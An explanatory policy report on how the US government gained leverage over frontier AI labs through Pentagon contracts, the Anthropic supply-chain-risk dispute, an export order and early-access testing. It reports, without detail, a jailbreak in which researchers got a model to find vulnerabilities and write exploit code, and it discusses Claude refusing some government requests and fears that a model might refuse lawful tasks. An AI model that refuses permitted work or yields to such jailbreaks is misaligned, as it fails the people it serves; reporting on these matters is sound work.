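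The announcement made the change look larger than it was. OpenAI confirmed that its agreement was the one it had announced in March. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reported that Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years, and that it was not clear their new agreements changed much. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reported that Reflection had not yet released a model, and that its spokeswoman described the deal as a "shared understanding".

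The terms also varied. A person familiar with one company's agreement said it called for human oversight when AI systems act with some autonomy, and for use consistent with civil liberties. These terms resemble the protections Anthropic had wanted, so the Pentagon was apparently willing to include such protections in a contract. It may have objected mainly to a limit that a company could enforce against a use the government considered lawful.

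Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it would have been irresponsible to depend on one supplier. By the end of August, staff could use Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini through GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Having several suppliers also weakens the bargaining position of any lab that objects to the Pentagon's terms.

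Nvidia and Reflection work on open models, which a customer can inspect and modify. If the Pentagon ran such a model on its own computers, the developer could not update its filters or withdraw the service. But the department would have to find and fix the model's faults itself, or pay someone to do it. For now, it would probably also give up some performance, because the most capable models are not open.

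### Near-free chatbots for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies got access to the labs' models largely through the General Services Administration (GSA). In August 2025 it announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, for $1 each (GSA, 2025). Google followed two weeks later with a heavily discounted package of AI and cloud services.

The low prices let agencies try the tools before committing to a long-term purchase. GSA estimates that its AI deals have widened access for about 3.5 million federal employees and saved about $1.4 billion, which comes to about $400 per employee. The savings estimate is too high if GSA measured against the labs' normal prices, because many agencies would not have paid them.

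The labs gained users who may not want to leave. OpenAI says that more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT by late 2026, and that its tools helped Georgia's Department of Revenue cut the time needed to digitise a tax form from as much as two weeks to 15 minutes. OpenAI's current half-price offer runs for 27 months from October 2026, so agencies could have to choose between paying more and giving up the tools at the end of 2028. An office that had reorganised its work around such a time saving would be reluctant to give them up.

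These agencies have little say over the terms, because they order through GSA's master agreement. OpenAI's latest deal includes GSA's conditions for protecting government data. GSA has also proposed extending the "any lawful" rule to civilian purchases, with a draft clause that would bar AI systems from refusing work because of a vendor's discretionary policies. If GSA adopted it, labs selling to civilian agencies would face much the same demand as those selling to the Pentagon.

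### Why Tillipman thinks contracts are a poor substitute for law

In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls the American approach "regulation by contract". The government negotiates rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons with individual companies, but she thinks Congress and the courts should decide those rules.

A contract binds only the parties that sign it. OpenAI's ban on domestic surveillance covers OpenAI's system, so it does not stop the Pentagon from using Grok for the same task. OpenAI and the Pentagon can also change their terms quickly and in private. OpenAI strengthened its terms in March in response to public anger, but a later amendment could weaken them without the public knowing.

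Enforcement is weak too. Under a standard federal contract, a company that believes the government has broken the terms must usually keep working and seek money later, which can take months or years. An other transaction agreement falls outside the law that governs those disputes, so the company has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract, but termination does not undo a use that has already happened, and it may not be possible in a war. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before the military had a replacement.

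A lab may not know that the government has broken its terms. The Intercept reported that Dario Amodei told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. OpenAI might see more through its filters and embedded staff, but only of the work that passes through its own systems.

Tillipman thinks the contract terms have some value. OpenAI could not normally sue over other people's constitutional rights, but if the contract repeats those rights, OpenAI could claim that the government had broken the agreement. The Constitution and surveillance laws also apply whatever the contract contains. But she objects that the officials using the model decide, at least at first, how those laws apply to it.

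### The Pentagon's reply

Hegseth told senators that Anthropic's position was like "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at". In his memorandum, Trump argued more formally that public trust in the military rests on an unbroken chain of command and accountability from the democratic process through civilian leaders to the troops. On this view, the executives of an AI lab should not decide which lawful operations the country may carry out, because nobody elected them.

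Much of this is persuasive. A commander needs to know that a supplier will not switch off a system during an operation. Khlaaf, who strongly criticises the Pentagon's deals, also worries about private companies making wartime decisions that belong to the state. Even if a lab's current managers had good reasons to veto a military operation, later managers could use the same power for bad ones.

The comparison with Boeing is less convincing. An aircraft cannot refuse an order, and its manufacturer does not usually monitor each flight. A lab that supplies a model through the cloud keeps running and changing it, so its staff are more directly involved in what the model does. A company may also decline to sell something for a particular use, which is different from withdrawing it once troops rely on it.

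The argument that elected government should decide also supports Tillipman's case more than Hegseth's, because Congress is elected too. She wants legislators and judges, not suppliers, to set the limits. "Any lawful use" would be a much better rule if the law clearly covered these uses and someone outside the Pentagon checked compliance. Congress could forbid suppliers to disable military systems during operations, and ban the forms of surveillance and autonomous attack that labs have tried to exclude by contract. The military would then have reliable tools, and the limits would apply whichever lab's model it used.

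## The Anthropic dispute: what happens when a lab refuses the state's terms

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose, insisting on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and within days the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk under two laws. A federal court in California struck down one designation in August. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, and Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider.

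### How the negotiations broke down

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these facts as undisputed. Anthropic's policy for military users already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited the two uses that later caused the dispute.

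In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", terms that OpenAI, Google and xAI later broadly accepted. Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

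Amodei had a different reason for each exception. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, an objection that could stop applying as models improve. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and better models would probably strengthen that objection.

The Pentagon became more suspicious after an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael took this as questioning whether the use was proper. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and nobody has produced evidence that the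 company tried to stop it.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

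### What the Defense Production Act could have done

Priority orders under the Defense Production Act, known as "rated" orders, could have put the Pentagon first in the queue for Claude. A company must normally accept such an order, and wilful refusal is a crime.

Changing the terms of supply is harder, because the Commerce Department's regulations under the Act let suppliers reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet their regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something they do not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, since every customer has to accept one. It could also have argued that a version of Claude retrained to do tasks it now refuses would be a new product.

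The government had a reasonable answer to the second argument. For Claude Gov, the two exceptions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. The Pentagon could therefore have ordered the existing model and disputed only the wording. It could also have argued that "terms of sale" covers matters like price and payment but not how a customer uses the product. Hegseth never issued such an order, so no court had to decide whether these arguments were right.

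The two threats were also hard to reconcile, because an order under the Act would have treated Claude as essential to national defence and a designation would have treated it as a danger. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later cited this inconsistency as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage.

### The orders of 27 February

Trump posted his order on social media about an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave departments that already relied on it, such as Defense, up to six months. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the transition.

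A little over an hour later, Hegseth went further in his own post, ordering his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declaring that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer that supplies the military from using Claude to answer letters from airline passengers.

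Civilian agencies complied quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, the General Services Administration suspended it on the government's shared AI site, and the Treasury and the State Department began removing it. None of these agencies had complained that Claude was a security risk.

Michael wrote the four-page risk assessment on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designations the next day. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

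### How the two designation laws differ

Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Hegseth used two laws and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Congress passed the older law, Section 3252, to protect the military's most sensitive computer systems from hostile suppliers. The newer one, Section 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers purchasing across the government.

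| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Where it applies | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology that federal agencies buy |
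| Main safeguard | A written finding that nothing milder would work, with an explanation to Congress | Notice to the company and a chance to reply, which the agency can postpone if the matter is urgent |
| Which court hears a challenge | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Result for Anthropic | Struck down in August | Upheld in September |

Neither law authorised the ban in Hegseth's post. Under Section 4713, the Pentagon ordered its own offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers.

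### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March, then ruled against all three on 27 August. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

Most of the case concerned whether Anthropic had the technical ability to interfere with Claude while the military was using it. Michael warned in the assessment that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not contradict, that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Each new version is a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use.

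The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he wrote only about the risk in future versions. By the summer the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings a buyer cannot inspect. It relied instead on a loss of trust in the company.

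Lin did not think a loss of trust met the law's definition. Section 3252 is about an adversary's sabotage or subversion, which she took to mean covert acts, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that Hegseth had skipped two safeguards:

- He had to consider less drastic measures. His papers asserted that none would work, without discussing any.
- The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth used Michael's, although Michael was negotiating the contract.

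Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech by punishing the company for its public criticism. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "arrogance", and Michael said in his assessment that the risk had grown as the company became more hostile in the press. Lin found that the government had also denied Anthropic due process by acting before the company could answer the accusations.

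The government won on some points. Lin rejected Anthropic's broader claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and several agencies avoided part of the judgment because they had taken only temporary steps or none.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

In April the appeals court refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The Pentagon reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June, so Anthropic filed a second challenge to protect its position (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

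The court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, based much of the decision on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word must refer to hostile conduct because it is listed alongside sabotage and malicious functions. Katsas read it in its ordinary, neutral sense. He reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse some tasks, and that the company's "noble intentions" do not matter.

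He also thought the Pentagon had good reason for concern. Claude had refused some government requests, and officials were unsure whether Anthropic's terms allowed its use in the overseas operation. A company willing to enforce its contract through training might supply a defence system that would "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

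The evidence of refusals is fairly weak. In the 2025 case that the government repeatedly cited, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which has stricter limits than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had also dropped the claim that Anthropic could alter an installed model, but the majority thought it was enough that the company trains Claude and could supply an altered update.

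Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reported that she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. She thought Congress had wanted to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that under the majority's reading a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being officially labelled a security threat.

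The two courts could interpret the two laws differently without contradicting each other, because only Section 3252 requires an adversary. Their findings on free speech are harder to reconcile, because Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same dispute. Lin concluded that the government would not have acted as it did without Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon excluded the company because it refused an essential contract term.

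The majority's reading of "manipulate" could affect every frontier lab. All of them train their models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI says it has full discretion over the safety filters around the models it supplies to the Pentagon. On this reading, those filters also count as manipulating the product. An agency would still have to find that the risk was significant and that no milder measure would work, but courts tend to defer to such findings on national security. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

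On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court's full bench to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive, though three cases are a small sample. The designation remains in force until the court decides.

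### How hard Claude was to replace

Hegseth called Anthropic's stance incompatible with American principles and, in the same post, required the company to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. The department could not switch Claude off immediately because staff had built work around it, and a replacement needed security approval and testing before it could run on the same networks.

By June, three months after the designation, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. That was quick for a department that takes years to buy most things, and it was possible largely because rival labs were willing to sell. Up to a third of the workflows still depended on Claude, and those may have been the hardest to move.

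Other parts of the government became more interested in Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration. News reports in the court record said that NASA and the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had started using Mythos. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* reported that government employees and contractors were still using Claude that month, after Lin's temporary order.

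These dealings make it hard to believe that the whole government saw Anthropic as a likely saboteur. They also show that an excluded lab can regain some influence by building something the state wants and cannot get elsewhere.

### The effect on customers and contractors

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic after the February orders, worried about the consequences of dealing with it. One partner, which paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian health agency. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service summary for legislators by Harris and Cho, reports that some defence contractors stopped using Claude while others waited to see how the conflict ended.

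The September ruling renewed the pressure on contractors. They may have to certify that their defence work contains no Anthropic products, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. They therefore need to find indirect uses too, such as a subcontractor's program that relies on Claude. Suppose an engineering firm has 5,000 employees, 400 of whom work on Pentagon contracts. The order lets the other 4,600 use Claude, but the firm would have to keep the two groups' tools and documents separate and prove it. Buying a rival's model for everyone might be cheaper. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

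A narrow order can therefore cost a lab much more business than it legally forbids. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The company had an interest in making the harm look large.

The dispute seems to have helped Anthropic with the public. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. App rankings are a poor guide to revenue, though, because most people who download a free app never pay for it.

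### Could Anthropic afford to refuse?

The federal government supplied under 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so the direct loss was trivial. Harris and Cho found only one contract with the company, worth $18,960, in the public federal spending database. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May and $81 billion at the end of October. In November it completed a heavily oversubscribed flotation while the Section 4713 designation was in force.

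These figures support the view that a lab with plenty of private customers can refuse the state's terms, but they don't show how risky the decision looked in February. If the restrictions threatened $3 billion a year of business, that was 21% of Anthropic's annualised revenue when Amodei refused. The same amount would be less than 4% of the October figure. The company's growth removed much of the danger, but Anthropic could not have been sure of that growth when it refused.

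Lin gave little weight to the government's argument that Anthropic's revenue had kept rising, because most of the restrictions had been suspended since March under her temporary order. The growth shows that Anthropic could withstand exclusion from the Pentagon's own work, but not that it would have survived the ban in Hegseth's post.

That ban could have stopped Anthropic from getting computing power as well as customers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all do business with the military, as does SpaceX, which now rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic. If these companies had obeyed the post literally, Anthropic would have struggled to run its models at all. The government admitted in court that Hegseth had no legal authority for the ban, but never withdrew it. Lin noted that the Pentagon could have enforced it quietly, by not giving new contracts to companies that ignored it.

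Anthropic was able to refuse because it had private revenue and a court acted within a month. A lab with the same share of federal income but less cash, or one whose main cloud supplier was more anxious to please the Pentagon, might have given in before any judge ruled. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of this risk to its private business.

### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

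The Pentagon's best argument is that officers may not have time to ask Anthropic for permission in an emergency. If a missile were ten minutes from its target, they could not spend five minutes explaining the situation to the company. Michael says in his own statement to the court that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company for permission if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Lin read this as an offer to allow exceptions, not a demand to approve operations. Even if Lin is right, a commander would have reason not to rely on such an arrangement.

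The Pentagon also had reason to worry about refusals it could not predict. A model that Anthropic had trained to avoid autonomous attacks might also refuse a lawful task that looked similar. Tests would find some of these failures but probably not all. This is a good reason to prefer a supplier that accepts the military's terms, or to insist on more testing. But the concern applies to every closed model, including those of the labs that signed.

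This is a weaker reason for a designation, because a customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another model. The government replied that ending its own agreement would not remove Claude from other contractors' products, such as Palantir's Maven system. That is a real problem, but Michael's assessment never mentioned it, and Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors. The Pentagon could also have told its contractors which models it would accept.

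### What Congress could settle

If Amodei is right that surveillance law has not kept up with AI, Anthropic's refusal is a poor remedy because it does not bind other labs. Limits set by Congress, which Tillipman prefers, would bind every lab and also address the Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives.

Congress could also decide what counts as a supply-chain risk. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant. Legislators could amend Section 4713 to require hostile intent. If they agree with Katsas, they could instead let agencies exclude a supplier over its terms, but only after a hearing and without labelling it a security threat.

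Lawmakers would also need to enforce the checks they already have. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell several committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters that discussed no such measures, and Congress did not ask him for more.

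## Export orders, early access and equity stakes: control without large contracts

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government was a very minor customer of Anthropic, but its order led the company to switch off both models for every customer. The department lifted the order 18 days later.

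### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released both on 9 June. Fable went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos went with fewer safeguards to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, or a way round some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

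Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters (2026), which saw the letter. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

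Anthropic also disputed the danger. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all the models it tested, including one from a Chinese lab, could write the same exploit. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers. But these were the company's own tests, and officials may have feared that the technique would work on more dangerous tasks. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. The government has not published that evaluation.

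### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has regularly sent such letters to stop chip makers supplying particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Lutnick's letter relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries.

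Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why lawyers found the order surprising. The department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the code or the technology behind it. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power.

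The order also covered far more people than the regulation seems to. As the Harvard Law Review pointed out, the regulation concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, but the order applied to foreign nationals from every country. A Canadian accountant, for example, would have needed a licence.

Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the 2018 law's process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public before controlling an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that none was needed, because these letters don't follow the same procedure as licences. The legislators had asked about a separate requirement in the law, so this does not settle their question. A customer with employees in Canada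 sued to overturn the order, which the department withdrew before the end of the month.

### Why everyone lost access

The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Blocking overseas internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

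Many people also use Claude through another company's software. Suppose a bank's customer service program sends Anthropic requests on behalf of 300 staff. Anthropic may see only the bank's account and be unable to tell which requests come from the foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses to look for such indirect connections. Anthropic's older models remained available, which limited the disruption.

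### What Anthropic agreed to

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of attempts, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The department lifted the order on 30 June but reserved the right to reimpose it if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

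Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, create teams to work on shared government priorities, and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation, so the order was not the only cause. Still, the government obtained staff time and computing power that a customer would normally pay for.

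### Early access to unreleased models

Ten days before the export order, President Trump had signed an executive order on early access. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary framework that works roughly as follows:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems.
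2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, which may be well before the public launch. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* in Tom's Hardware.

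By May, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In June the White House publicly pressed Meta to join them, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

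### Can a lab say no?

A lab can legally decline. The executive order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release. But that sentence does not remove the government's powers under other laws, and Lutnick used one within two weeks. When he lifted the restrictions, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

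Asked what would happen if the next lab did not come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), an article by lawyers on Mondaq, had already suggested that taking part might be close to compulsory in practice.

In late June OpenAI agreed to a government request to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first, but said this should not become the long-term default. The request makes it less likely that officials were concerned only with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply-chain risk. But the government had given Anthropic a binding order rather than a request, and it has not explained the difference.

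Cooperation did not protect Anthropic either. The government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the model's launch, then issued the export order three days after the launch. Labs therefore have a strong reason to fear refusing early access, but no assurance that officials won't restrict a model they have already examined.

The terms of the framework are also secret. The White House finalised it in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the executive order classified the tests and the threshold, but not the framework itself. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and smaller labs worried that the rules would entrench the largest firms, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its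 AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Outsiders cannot assess that concern without the text.

### The Intel stake

The government can also seek influence by owning shares. In August 2025 it agreed to buy about 10% of Intel, the American chip maker, for $8.9 billion. It paid $20.47 a share, about 17% less than the market price that day. It used money it had already planned to give Intel, made up of $5.7 billion in grants that the company had won but not yet received and $3.2 billion awarded under a programme to make secure chips for the military.

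The stake carries few formal rights. The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel's ownership of its chip manufacturing business falls below 51%, which discourages Intel from selling the business. In return for the stake, the government gave up its right to reclaim $2.2 billion in earlier grants or share in the resulting profits. The grant conditions may therefore have given it more say over Intel's conduct than its shares do.

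Informal pressure may matter more. Two weeks before the deal, when the government did not yet own any of Intel, Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Trump dropped the demand after meeting Tan.

A much smaller holding can give a government more power if it comes with different terms. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the American government received a single "golden share", which lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad or closing some plants early. For a frontier lab, the equivalent would be a veto over selling the company or moving its model weights overseas.

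### A tenth of a trillion-dollar lab

After the Intel deal, Trump wrote that he would make similar deals "all day long", referring to companies in general. Neither the commitments Anthropic announced in June nor the White House accord six AI companies signed in September gave the government any shares.

At a lab valued at $1 trillion, buying 10% from existing shareholders would cost $100 billion. Buying newly issued shares would cost about $111 billion, because the new money would raise the company's value to $1.111 trillion. At the discount the government got from Intel, the existing shares would cost about $83 billion. Any of these sums would fund most of a year of a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The labs have no unpaid federal grants of that size for the government to convert into shares, so Congress would probably have to appropriate the money.

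A $100 billion stake with ordinary rights would let the government share in a lab's profits but buy it very little control. With one vote per share, the government would hold 10% of the votes. It would hold only 5% if the founders controlled 50.1%, as they do on most matters at Anthropic, and the other shareholders divided the rest in proportion to their shares. If the government also promised to support the board, as it did at Intel, it could hardly use its votes to change the lab's policy.

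Owning shares could also make officials reluctant to act against the lab. If an order like the one in June cut the lab's value by a fifth, the government would lose $20 billion on its stake.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. Vice President JD Vance and Pete Hegseth are members, while former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks take part from outside the government, Hindustan Times reported.

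The Force coordinates agencies, and its report to Trump will cover subjects including cybersecurity, civil liberties and the costs of excessive regulation. If the 120 days it has to deliver the report began with Trump's announcement on 4 October 2026, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The Force can recommend a legal duty to report security breaches, but only Congress could impose one on every lab.

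Some of the Force's members have powers of their own. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, and Hegseth can exclude suppliers from military work. A lab would therefore be unwise to ignore a request from the Force's members, even if the Force never issues an order.

The September accord is also weaker than it may sound. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that it is a single page in which the six companies voluntarily promise internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee. By early December, the companies had agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and wanted the committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). If they keep to these dates, the accord will have led to some real inspection without a law or a contract.

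Calling certain labs "national champions", companies that a government favours as the country's leaders in an industry, would not give the state new power over them either. The label would matter if the government also gave those labs money, chips or permits that it could later withdraw.

### How China steers its labs

In 2017, China's science ministry named AI champions, assigning self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. Being chosen brought prestige and official support but did not determine which companies would lead. DeepSeek, whose models surprised American competitors in early 2025, was founded in 2023 with money from a private hedge fund.

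The Chinese government owns few of the leading labs outright, though state funds have invested in some, including Zhipu. It influences the labs partly through national plans, which signal to local governments, state banks and state-owned companies what to fund and buy. After DeepSeek's success, for example, many local governments quickly adopted its models.

Filing rules give the state more direct control over model outputs. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard calls for a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The American framework has no comparable rule on outputs.

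China's Communist Party has committees inside many private companies, and senior officials meet founders directly. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. This gave the state more formal influence over the subsidiary than the US government got over Intel with its 10% stake.

But even under this system, officials have trouble directing research. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried, but after persistent technical problems it went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model.

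### What an order cannot buy

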